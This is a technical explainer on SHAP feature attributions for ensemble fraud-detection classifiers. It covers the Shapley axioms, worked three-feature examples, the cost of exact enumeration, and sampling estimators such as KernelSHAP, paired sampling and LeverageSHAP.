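# SHAP explanations of ensemble classifiers: what Shapley attributions guarantee and what they cost at scale

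## How ensembles score a case and how the Shapley value divides the score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It divides the number the model gives for one case among the case's features, which are the input values the model uses. For example, it could divide a card payment's fraud score among the amount, the device and the card's country of issue. SHAP divides the score using the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players earns by cooperating.

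An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one score or label. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that named SHAP, starts from the observation that a simple model is its own best explanation but an ensemble is too complicated to be one. This makes ensembles an obvious target for SHAP. In card-fraud detection, for example, a model scores every payment, a high score alerts a human investigator, and the investigator wants to know what raised the score. The arithmetic of the Shapley division is settled, but people disagree about what should replace a feature when it is treated as unknown, how much computing an accurate answer is worth, and whether the answer helps the investigator.

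### Trees, forests and boosted models

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about a case's features, such as whether the amount is above $300 and, if so, whether the card has been used with this device before. Each answer sends the case down one branch until it reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a number. In the simplest kind of fraud tree, that number is the share of fraud among the training cases that reached that leaf.

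A single decision tree is easy to read but usually predicts poorly, so practitioners combine many. A random forest grows large trees independently, each on a random sample of the training cases and features, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting grows small trees in sequence, training each to predict the error left by the earlier ones, and outputs a weighted sum of their predictions. According to NVIDIA's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Detect Fraud*, a company account of a prize-winning fraud model, the forest's averaging mainly guards against overfitting (learning noise in the training data), while boosting mainly corrects what small trees miss. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for gradient boosting.

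Ensembles can be large. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) trained XGBoost detectors with 500 trees, each up to seven questions deep. A payment follows one path through each tree to one of up to 128 leaves, and the model computes its score from the numbers at the 500 leaves it reaches. An investigator could check any one of those paths by hand but would learn very little about the total.

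### Votes and stacks

An ensemble can include models other than trees. *Ensembles*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, lists voting and stacking, which can combine models of any type, alongside forests and boosting.

Soft voting averages the members' numerical scores, while hard voting counts the class labels they output. The two methods can classify the same case differently. For example, if three detectors score a payment 0.45, 0.48 and 0.90, and scores of 0.50 or higher count as fraud, soft voting gives 0.61 and classifies the payment as fraud, while hard voting classifies it as legitimate by two votes to one.

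A stack replaces the fixed voting rule with a meta-learner, a model trained on the base models' outputs to learn how much to rely on each. Almalki and Masud (2025), in *Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods*, built one for card fraud. They first trained an XGBoost model on all the available features and kept the 30 with the largest mean absolute SHAP values. They then trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models on those 30 features, and another XGBoost model made the final decision from their three predictions. Because this meta-learner receives only the predictions, and not the transaction amount or card details, it is awkward to say what the amount contributed to the decision.

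### What a detector puts out

An explanation must specify which score it divides. A fraud detector may output a probability of fraud between 0 and 1. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs as log-odds and convert the sum to a probability only at the end. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so probabilities of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.62 become about −3.9, 0 and about 0.5. A detector may also use a threshold to output only a label, fraud or legitimate.

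Detectors that learn without fraud labels produce an anomaly score, which measures how unusual a case is. A common example is the isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives a high score to any case that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. *SilIF* (2026) applies an extended version to card transactions. A case with a high score is rare but not necessarily fraudulent.

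Wu points out that XGBoost's probability scores are not calibrated, so the share of actual fraud among payments scored 0.6 may not be 60 percent. Wu therefore uses the scores only to rank payments and treats a fixed top share as alerts, from the highest 0.1 percent to the highest 5 percent. In one of Wu's test sets, which has 118,108 payments, the top 1 percent is about 1,180 alerts.

### The IEEE-CIS card-fraud data

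That test set comes from the IEEE-CIS Fraud Detection dataset, the standard public benchmark in this area. The payments company Vesta supplied real e-commerce transactions for a Kaggle competition that ran from July to October 2019 and drew 6,381 teams. The labeled data contains 590,540 transactions. *Privacy-Preserving Credit Card Fraud Detection using Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) reports that 20,663 of them, or 3.5 percent, are fraudulent.

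Published feature counts differ slightly. *SCAFDS* (2026), a study of interbank fraud, gives 432 after joining the dataset's transaction table to its table of identity and device data. The homomorphic-encryption study gives 431 and lists the timestamp separately. *SilIF* gives 393, which fits the transaction table alone. Some columns have plain meanings, such as the amount, the product code and the purchaser's email domain, but most do not. Vesta masked the meanings of most of the 14 counting features, 15 time gaps, nine match indicators and 339 features that it engineered itself and labeled V1 to V339.

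The V columns are hard to interpret and largely redundant, and both properties matter for SHAP. V258 was the most important feature in the XGBoost model of the team that won the competition, but an investigator who learns that V258 added 0.2 to a score has learned very little. For this reason, Wu ran the SHAP part of the study on a synthetic dataset with readable fields. The winning team found the V columns so redundant that it sorted them into groups with correlations above 0.75 and kept one column from each group. Its final entry combined XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM models, so the benchmark's best-known solution is an ensemble of ensembles.

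### From a game to a model

Shapley's original problem was how to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating, given the amount that every subset of them (a coalition) would earn. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls his answer a central solution concept of cooperative game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

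In a model, the players are the features. A coalition is a subset of features that keep their values while the others count as missing. The value function, v(S), gives the model's output when only the features in coalition S are known. Most models cannot run with arbitrary features missing, so values from background data usually fill the gaps. Background data is a set of reference cases, such as a sample of past payments. A single reference case is called a baseline.

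There are three common value functions:

- The interventional value function fills the missing features from the background data regardless of the features kept, and averages the resulting outputs.
- The conditional value function fills them from their distribution given the features kept, so that v(S) is the expected output among cases that share those values.
- The path-dependent value function works only for trees. Where a tree asks about a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

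Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. The columns of IEEE-CIS are plainly not independent, and researchers still dispute which version to use.

With d features and a value function in hand, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

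where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in output when i joins S. The first bracket is a weight with a simple meaning. Suppose the features arrive one at a time in random order. There are d! possible orders. In |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them, the members of S come first, then i, then everyone else. The weight is therefore the probability that i arrives to find exactly S already there, and φᵢ is the average change that i makes on arrival.

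An empty coalition in Shapley's game has a value of zero, but a model has an average output even when no feature is known. SHAP therefore makes the attributions sum to the case's output minus the average output on the background data. This property is called efficiency, and it is one of four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together.

### Three features worked through

An invented detector uses three features: the payment amount (A), whether the device is new (D) and whether the card is foreign (C). The baseline is an ordinary payment, a small one from a familiar device with a domestic card, and it scores 0.02. The payment being explained is a large one from a new device with a foreign card, and it scores 0.62. The score for the coalition AD is the detector's output for the large amount and the new device with the baseline's domestic card. Scoring every coalition this way gives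 eight scores.

| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| A | 0.10 |
| D | 0.06 |
| C | 0.04 |
| A, D | 0.50 |
| A, C | 0.14 |
| D, C | 0.10 |
| A, D, C | 0.62 |

Three features can be added in six orders. In the order A, D, C, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.10 to 0.50 to 0.62, so the amount gets 0.08 of the credit, the device 0.40 and the card 0.12. The credits for the other five orders are calculated the same way.

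| Order of arrival | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, C | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| A, C, D | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| D, A, C | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| D, C, A | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C, A, D | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| C, D, A | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **0.29** | **0.25** | **0.06** |

The formula gives the same result with fewer terms because it groups the orders that share a coalition. For the amount, it gives ⅓ × 0.08 + ⅙ × 0.44 + ⅙ × 0.10 + ⅓ × 0.52 = 0.29. The three attributions sum to 0.60, the difference between the case's score of 0.62 and the baseline's 0.02.

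A SHAP value means little unless the reader knows which output it divides, because the shares change with the output. On the log-odds scale, the same eight scores give the amount 49 percent of the total, the device 38 percent and the card 13 percent, compared with 48, 42 and 10 percent on the probability scale. If the detector output only a label, with scores of 0.50 or more labelled fraud, the amount and the device would each get half the credit and the foreign card would get none, because adding the card never changes a coalition's label.

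### How the idea reached machine learning

Blanking out each feature in turn and measuring how far the score falls is less work than averaging over every order, but it can miss features that matter. Existing general-purpose methods worked this way when Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, brought the Shapley value to the explanation of single classifications. Their counterexample is the logical expression "1 OR 1". The result is still 1 if either value is hidden alone, so blanking one value at a time wrongly gives both values no importance.

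In the fraud example, the error is in the opposite direction. Replacing the amount with the baseline's lowers the score by 0.52, replacing the device lowers it by 0.48, and replacing the card lowers it by 0.12. These drops add up to 1.12, nearly twice the 0.60 to be explained, because the drops for amount and device each include their joint effect.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy considers every subset of features, finds what each combination adds beyond its parts, and splits that amount equally among the features involved. They proved that each feature's total share is its Shapley value. In "1 OR 1", with every input equally likely beforehand, the expected result is ¾ when both values are hidden and 1 once either is known. The two values split the rise of ¼ equally, so each gets ⅛.

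The amount's 0.29 breaks down the same way. A large amount alone adds 0.08 and a new device alone adds 0.04, but together they add 0.48, a surplus of 0.36. The amount gets half of that surplus, 0.18. It also gets 0.01, half of its small surplus with the foreign card, and 0.02, a third of the surplus that appears only when all three are present. Joint effects therefore account for 0.21 of the 0.29. If the amount had been ordinary, the score would have been 0.52 lower, so an investigator who read 0.29 as the size of that drop would greatly underestimate it.

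In 2014 the same two researchers extended the approach to models that predict quantities as well as classes. It became widely used after Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. They observed that six existing explanation methods, several with no obvious link to game theory, all describe a prediction as a starting value plus one term per feature. They argued that only the Shapley values meet a short list of reasonable conditions for explanations of this form. They also gave practical ways to estimate the values, including KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the scores of sampled coalitions. They used the conditional definition of a missing feature, but their estimators could fall back on treating features as independent, and this mismatch has caused much later argument. By October 2025 their paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar (van Batenburg, 2025, *Mathematically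 rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*).

### Why the direct calculation explodes

Estimates are necessary because the Shapley formula requires a score for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so d features make 2ᵈ coalitions. The example has three features and therefore eight scores. Once computed, the same scores serve every feature.

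With m background cases, one explanation takes about m × 2ᵈ runs of the model, because the interventional value function runs the model once per coalition for every background case and averages the outputs. Wu's boosted detector scores an IEEE-CIS transaction in 4.5 microseconds on a laptop, which allows a rough estimate of the time needed to explain one transaction with a modest 100 background cases.

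| Features | Coalitions | Model runs | Time for one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 800 | 4 milliseconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 105 million | 8 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 107 billion | 5.6 days |
| 432 | about 10¹³⁰ | about 10¹³² | about 10¹¹⁹ years |

Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact enumeration at about 20 features. Almalki and Masud's stack is well past that limit even after they cut its inputs to 30, and each run takes more computation than a run of Wu's single model because four models have to produce an output. Faster hardware will not make exact enumeration feasible for the full set of IEEE-CIS columns. Computing Shapley values for that set requires either evaluating a small sample of the coalitions and accepting some error, or finding structure in the model that makes it unnecessary to evaluate every one.

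## The case for Shapley values: what the axioms guarantee for an ensemble

People who favor Shapley values hold that they are worth the computation of scoring 2ᵈ coalitions because no simpler attribution does the same job. They start from a few requirements for dividing a score, each hard to reject on its own, and cite a theorem that only one division meets them all. They add that one of these requirements is useful in practice for ensembles, because it lets an analyst explain a forest by explaining its trees.

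### The four axioms

The requirements, or axioms, apply to the value function v, which gives an output for every coalition of features.

- **Efficiency.** The attributions sum to v(all features) minus v(no features).
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal attributions.
- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
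- **Linearity.** If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) treat efficiency as part of how the problem is defined, since the task is to divide up the whole difference. Symmetry keeps irrelevant details, such as the order of a table's columns, from creating differences in credit. Linearity is the least obvious of the four axioms. They defend it because an attribution forces a linear form onto the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

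### Why only one division satisfies them

The invented detector with three features (amount A, new device D, foreign card C) is enough to show how the proof works. Subtracting the baseline score of 0.02 from every coalition's score leaves a sum of seven games, one for each non-empty group of features. Each game has a fixed value if the whole group is present and zero otherwise. Game theorists call these unanimity games.

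| Group that must be present | Pays | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A, D | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| D, C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, D, C | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **0.60** | **0.29** | **0.25** | **0.06** |

The axioms determine every attribution in each row. Features outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom. Features inside it get equal amounts by symmetry, and efficiency fixes their total. By linearity, the attributions for the full game are the sums of those in the rows. Any rule that satisfies all four axioms therefore gives 0.29, 0.25 and 0.06, the Shapley values. The argument works for any number of features because, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out, the unanimity games form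 a basis for all games, so every value function is a unique weighted sum of them.

The proof requires every axiom. Without symmetry, for example, an analyst could add the features in one fixed order and credit each with the change it produces when added. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop symmetry so that known causes can come before their effects. In their model of census incomes, sex had a fairly small Shapley value on average, but it had the largest attribution of any feature when sex, age, race and native country came first. Symmetry is therefore a substantive choice, and critics of Shapley values dispute both it and linearity.

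### Consistency in place of linearity

Lundberg and Lee argued from a different set of conditions. The first, local accuracy, is the same as efficiency and requires the starting value plus the attributions to equal the model's output. The second, missingness, assigns zero to any feature absent from the case, and all six methods they compared satisfied it. The third and most important, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall.

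Consistency, which game theorists call strong monotonicity, replaces both linearity and the dummy axiom. In the working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient division with this property. The theorem appeared in a journal in 1985.

Young's proof starts with a game where every coalition is worth zero, so symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. If a player adds nothing to any coalition in another game, their marginal contributions are the same as in the zero game, so monotonicity, applied in both directions, gives them zero too, which is the dummy axiom. Young then works through more complicated games by induction, removing unanimity games one at a time. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, calls it surprising that additivity follows as well.

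Consistency does not imply symmetry, though Lundberg and Lee thought it did and so left symmetry off their list. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample in which two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. Crediting them in a fixed order gives one feature 1 and the other 2, although they are interchangeable. This rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but it differs from the Shapley value, which gives each feature 1.5. The error barely weakens the case for Shapley values, because they are symmetric anyway and van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. Sarpong and Commey still give the theorem with three conditions.

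Consistency matters in practice for trees. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) argues that the existing attribution methods for tree ensembles already had the other properties and lacked only this one. A small example shows the problem. Suppose payments are divided evenly among the four combinations of amount (ordinary or large) and device (familiar or new). A tree that splits on device first scores large payments from new devices 0.80 and all others 0. One older method follows a payment down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average score. For a large payment from a new device, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.40 at the device split and to 0.80 at the amount split, so the amount gets 0.40.

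Suppose a retrained tree adds 0.10 for any large amount and splits on the amount first. The average goes from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.90, so the amount gets only 0.25. The amount matters more to the new model but receives less credit, only because the order of the splits changed. Its Shapley value, however, rises from 0.30 to 0.35.

### What linearity gives an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble's score is a weighted sum of its members' scores, f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … , with weights that do not vary from case to case. To find v(S), the analyst fills in the missing features and averages the outputs. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the ensemble's value function is

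v(S) = w₁v₁(S) + w₂v₂(S) + …

for every coalition S. The same holds for every marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and therefore for the Shapley value, which is an average of marginal contributions:

φᵢ(f) = w₁φᵢ(f₁) + w₂φᵢ(f₂) + …

Frye and colleagues explain the linearity axiom for models this way. It holds for two small two-feature detectors combined by soft voting with equal weights.

| | Forest | Boosted model | Average of the two |
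|---|---|---|---|
| Score, neither feature kept | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Score, amount kept | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Score, device kept | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Score, both kept | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Attribution to amount | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution to device | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The attributions in the last column are the same whether the analyst computes them from the averaged scores or averages the attributions in the two columns beside them. With weights of ¾ for the forest and ¼ for the boosted model, both methods give 0.265 and 0.185.

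Additivity applies to a random forest, which averages its trees, and to a boosted classifier, as long as the explanation divides up the log-odds, which are the sum of the trees' outputs. Explaining Wu's 500-tree detector can therefore be split into 500 small problems, one per tree, and the exact algorithms for tree ensembles depend on this.

The members must share an output scale. A soft vote that averages probabilities needs attributions of probabilities from every member, so a boosted member's log-odds attributions cannot be used. The members must also share background data, because attributions are relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½, but against (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Averaging attributions computed against different baselines gives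 numbers that do not describe a comparison with any single baseline.

When ensemble members use different features, the conditional value function can credit a feature for the output of a member that does not use it. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model outputs y² and does not use x. The case to explain has x = 5 and y = 5, which is very rare. In nearly all other cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so learning that either feature is 5 identifies the case. The conditional value function therefore splits the rise in output, from about 2.5 to 25, equally between x and y. This does not violate the dummy axiom, which guarantees zero attribution only to features that never change a coalition's value. Here x does change it, because knowing x reveals y and so changes the expected output.

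A second model outputs x. Explaining each model over only the feature it uses gives 22.5 to y and 4 to x, but explaining the sum of the two models gives 13.25 to each feature. Sundararajan and Najmi present this mismatch as a failure of linearity. The totals agree if both models are explained over both features, because each feature then gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second. The interventional value function avoids the problem because it gives zero to any feature that a member doesn't use.

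### Thresholds, probabilities and meta-learners

Linearity does not help once a non-linear function is applied to the combined score. The Shapley values of the final output still exist and satisfy all four axioms, but averaging the members' attributions does not produce them.

A threshold is the clearest example. In the three-feature example, a threshold of 0.50 reduced the foreign card's attribution to zero, and other thresholds give different attributions.

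| Output explained | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| Label, threshold 0.12 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Label, threshold 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Label, threshold 0.55 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the foreign card's share of the credit from zero to a third, although the model and the payment are the same. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds a related instability in binary decisions, where two cases with similar features can have very different attributions if they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Hard voting applies one threshold inside each member and another to the vote count. Linearity holds for the share of members voting "fraud" but not for the winning label, and a majority vote also makes exact computation hard.

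Converting log-odds to a probability causes a milder version of the same break. Take a boosted model whose log-odds are −4 at baseline, plus 3 for a large amount and 1 for a new device. The new device's Shapley value is always 1 in log-odds, but in probability it is 0.03 if the amount is ordinary and 0.13 if the amount is large, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability much more near one half than near zero. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* derives the general result that, for a model that is linear in log-odds, a feature's Shapley value for the log-odds depends only on that feature, but its Shapley value for the probability depends on all the features. The choice of scale can also change which features look important overall. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), rescaling log-odds attributions to probabilities changed the ranking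 of features.

Even "explained in log-odds" can be ambiguous, because the analyst may average over the missing features before or after converting to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a coalition for which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the corresponding probabilities gives about 0.74, which converts to log-odds of about 1.05. The two methods therefore define different value functions, which in general have different Shapley values.

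A stack has the same problem if its meta-learner is non-linear. Suppose the meta-learner outputs the lower of the two scores in the forest-and-boosting example. Its scores are 0.02 with neither feature, 0.10 with the amount, 0.06 with the device and 0.40 with both, so the Shapley values are 0.21 for the amount and 0.17 for the device. The amount's values were 0.26 in the forest and 0.28 in the boosted model, and no weighted average of those two numbers is 0.21. Almalki and Masud's XGBoost meta-learner is also non-linear. To explain such a stack, an analyst must either treat it as one opaque model or use an additional rule to pass credit back through its layers.

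### Dividing a score is not explaining fraud

These guarantees cover only how v is divided, not what causes fraud. If the training data came from a year in which one gang used stolen foreign cards, a detector may learn to raise the score of every foreign card. Its Shapley values would accurately reflect that effect on the score, even if foreign cards no longer had anything to do with fraud.

The axioms also don't imply anything about the effect of changing a feature. In the worked example, replacing the large amount with an ordinary one lowers the score by much more than the amount's attribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a starker example of a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets exactly 1/d of the output, whatever its value. The four axioms require this division,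 but it is useless for deciding which feature to change. Sarpong and Commey describe mistaking attribution for causal effect as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

The guarantees also apply only to exact Shapley values, and most software for arbitrary models returns estimates. An estimate can satisfy efficiency by construction and still be wrong. KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, which forces the attributions to add up correctly however few other coalitions it samples. Attributions estimated from a single random order also add up correctly. In the worked example, the attributions from the order A, D, C alone sum to exactly 0.60, but the amount gets less than a third of its exact Shapley value. Checking the total will catch some programming mistakes, but it cannot show whether the estimator sampled enough coalitions.

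## The case for sampling: estimating Shapley values for any model

Scoring every coalition becomes impractical at about 20 features, but an estimate may be good enough. People who favor sampling point to the ensembles that companies run. One bank may buy a fraud score from a vendor and see only the number returned for each payment. Another may average a boosted model with a neural network and then apply hand-written rules. Neither system has a structure that a specialized algorithm could exploit, but both return a score for any payment the bank sends, which is all a model-agnostic estimator needs. The case for sampling therefore depends on the claim that a good estimator can get close to the exact Shapley values from a tiny fraction of the 2ᵈ coalitions.

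Sampling also lets the analyst choose which output to explain. The same procedure works for a probability, a log-odds score, a label or the final output of a stacked ensemble, because the estimator uses only the numbers v(S). The amount of computation depends on the budget, which is the number of coalitions the estimator evaluates for one explanation.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator averages each feature's credit over a random sample of the d! orders in which the features can arrive.

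The estimates are right on average. Their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the three-feature example, the amount's credit ranged from 0.08 to 0.52 across the six orders, with a standard deviation of 0.205. An estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of about 0.02, and one from 400 orders about 0.01.

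Permutation sampling gets little information from each model run. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP* that each coalition's score helps to estimate the Shapley values of at most two features, the one just added and the one added next. With d features, each new order requires d − 1 new coalitions, since the empty and full coalitions are always the same. For 101 features, 11,000 coalitions are enough for only 110 orders.

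### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, estimates Shapley values by regression, so every score contributes to every feature's estimate.

1. Draw coalitions at random. Record each as a row with a 1 for every feature kept and a 0 for every feature missing.
2. For each coalition, fill in the missing features from the background data and compute v(S).
3. Give each coalition the weight w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ], known as the Shapley kernel. C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
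4. Find the attributions φ₁, …, φ_d that minimize

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φᵢ ]²

subject to the constraint that they sum to v(all features) − v(∅).

The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 30 features, a coalition of one feature has about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of 15. But there are 155 million coalitions of 15 features, so together they have about an eighth of the total weight of the 30 single-feature coalitions. The estimator usually draws coalitions with probability proportional to w(S) and then solves an unweighted regression, which has the same effect.

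The regression fits a sum of separate effects to a model that may be full of joint effects, so it is surprising that it returns the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit this theorem to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. The gap between two features' coefficients shows why it holds. Setting the derivatives of the weighted sum to zero gives, for any features i and j,

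φᵢ − φⱼ = 1/(d − 1) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ] / C(d − 2, |S|)

where S runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature. The right-hand side is the average advantage of adding i rather than j, taken first within each coalition size and then across sizes. The Shapley formula gives the same expression for the gap between two Shapley values, and the kernel is the weighting that makes the two agree. The constraint fixes the total, and the gaps and the total together determine every attribution.

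In the three-feature example, adding the amount contributes 0.04 more than adding the device, whether or not the card is present, so their Shapley values differ by 0.04. Adding the amount contributes 0.06 more than adding the card when the device is absent and 0.40 more when it is present, so their Shapley values differ by the average, 0.23. The three values must sum to 0.60, so the amount gets 0.29, the device 0.25 and the card 0.06.

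When the regression uses only a sample of coalitions, it gives an estimate. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that for large samples its errors follow a normal distribution and shrink with the square root of the number of draws, and they give a formula for each feature's standard error. When they ran KernelSHAP on a four-feature function 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, the formula matched the observed spread even at the smallest size, 256 draws. An analyst can estimate these standard errors from the coalitions already sampled and add an error bar to each attribution without running the model again.

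### Why pairing coalitions helps

Covert and Lee's *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposed evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the sampled coalition drops. The equivalent for permutation sampling is to follow each feature order with its reverse.

Pairing an order with its reverse can greatly reduce the sampling error. In the three-feature example, the amount is credited with 0.08 in the order A, D, C and 0.52 in the reverse, for an average of 0.30. The other two pairs average 0.30 and 0.27, so all three are close to the exact value of 0.29. The standard error of one pair is 0.014, compared with 0.145 for two orders drawn independently. Pairing works well here because most of the joint effects involve two features. Whichever of the amount and the device comes later in the order is credited with their whole surplus of 0.36, and reversing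 the order moves that credit to the other. Averaging the two orders therefore splits the surplus equally, as the Shapley value does. Only the three-way surplus of 0.06 causes any error.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove in general that if no joint effect involves more than two features, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. Paired KernelSHAP is also exact in that case once it has d − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. In the example, the pairs A with DC and D with AC give nearly exact values of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.04. Four coalitions drawn without pairing, such as A, D, C and AC, can give 0.18, 0.31 and 0.12, which wrongly puts the device ahead of the amount.

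Pairing also helps with models that have larger joint effects, and until 2026 nobody had a general explanation. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the estimates that a regression with all two-feature terms would return, although it never fits those terms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues then found the underlying reason. They split the value function into an odd part and an even part,

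v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / 2  and  v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

where Sᶜ is the complement of S, and proved that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Rearranging the Shapley formula makes this visible:

φᵢ = Σ [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / [ d × C(d − 1, |S| − 1) ]

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i. Anything that raises the scores of a coalition and its complement equally cancels out. For the amount, the four differences are 0 (A against DC), 0.46 (AD against C), 0.08 (AC against D) and 0.60 (everything against nothing). Weighted by ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, they add up to 0.29.

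Sampling a coalition together with its complement measures one of these differences directly. It also splits the regression into two independent regressions, one for the odd part of the value function and one for the even part, so the even part, which otherwise acts as noise, cannot distort the attributions.

Pairing is still not guaranteed to help when the number of evaluations is fixed, because it halves the number of independent draws. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that for large samples a pair never gives a larger variance than a single coalition, but a pair requires twice as many evaluations. *Adalina* (2026) shows that for estimators that average weighted scores, pairing lowers the error only if the product of the scores of a coalition and its complement is positive on average. But in tests with 10,000 coalitions, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues found that unpaired versions of their estimator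 did worse on every dataset.

Once both methods use pairs, neither is clearly better. In Mayer and Wüthrich's ten-feature example, permutation sampling had the smaller error per draw, but each of its draws requires 20 evaluations and each of KernelSHAP's requires two, so KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same computation. Permutation sampling has one advantage for ensembles that KernelSHAP lacks. If the value function is a sum of parts that use separate features, as in a soft vote between a member that uses only payment fields and one that uses only device fields, even a single order gives each group of features exactly the right total.

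### Choosing coalitions by leverage

A leverage score measures how much a data point can move a regression's fit. Musco and Witter, in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores instead of their kernel weights. In KernelSHAP's regression, the leverage score of a coalition S is 1 / C(d, |S|), so this means picking a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. The regression reweights the samples so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

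The resulting method, LeverageSHAP, spreads its samples more evenly across coalition sizes. With 30 features, sampling by kernel weight uses about 26 percent of the draws on coalitions that contain only one feature or all but one. LeverageSHAP uses about 7 percent on them and samples more from the middle sizes, where there are far more coalitions.

LeverageSHAP also comes with a guarantee for a finite budget. The analyst picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the number of sampled coalitions is at least a constant times

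d × log(d/δ) + d / (εδ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the fit over all 2ᵈ coalitions is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The required budget thus grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

The guarantee on the regression's fit also bounds the error in the attributions. The exact Shapley values achieve the smallest possible loss, and any departure from them increases it, so the sum of the squared attribution errors over all features is at most ε × d / (d − 1) times that smallest loss. When a model has strong joint effects, no sum of separate effects fits it well, so the smallest loss is large and the bound is loose.

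### Better surrogates

One can also view KernelSHAP as fitting a simple stand-in, or surrogate, to the value function and returning the surrogate's Shapley values. The surrogate is linear, so its Shapley values are its coefficients. A surrogate that fits the value function more closely should give better estimates, as long as its Shapley values are easy to compute.

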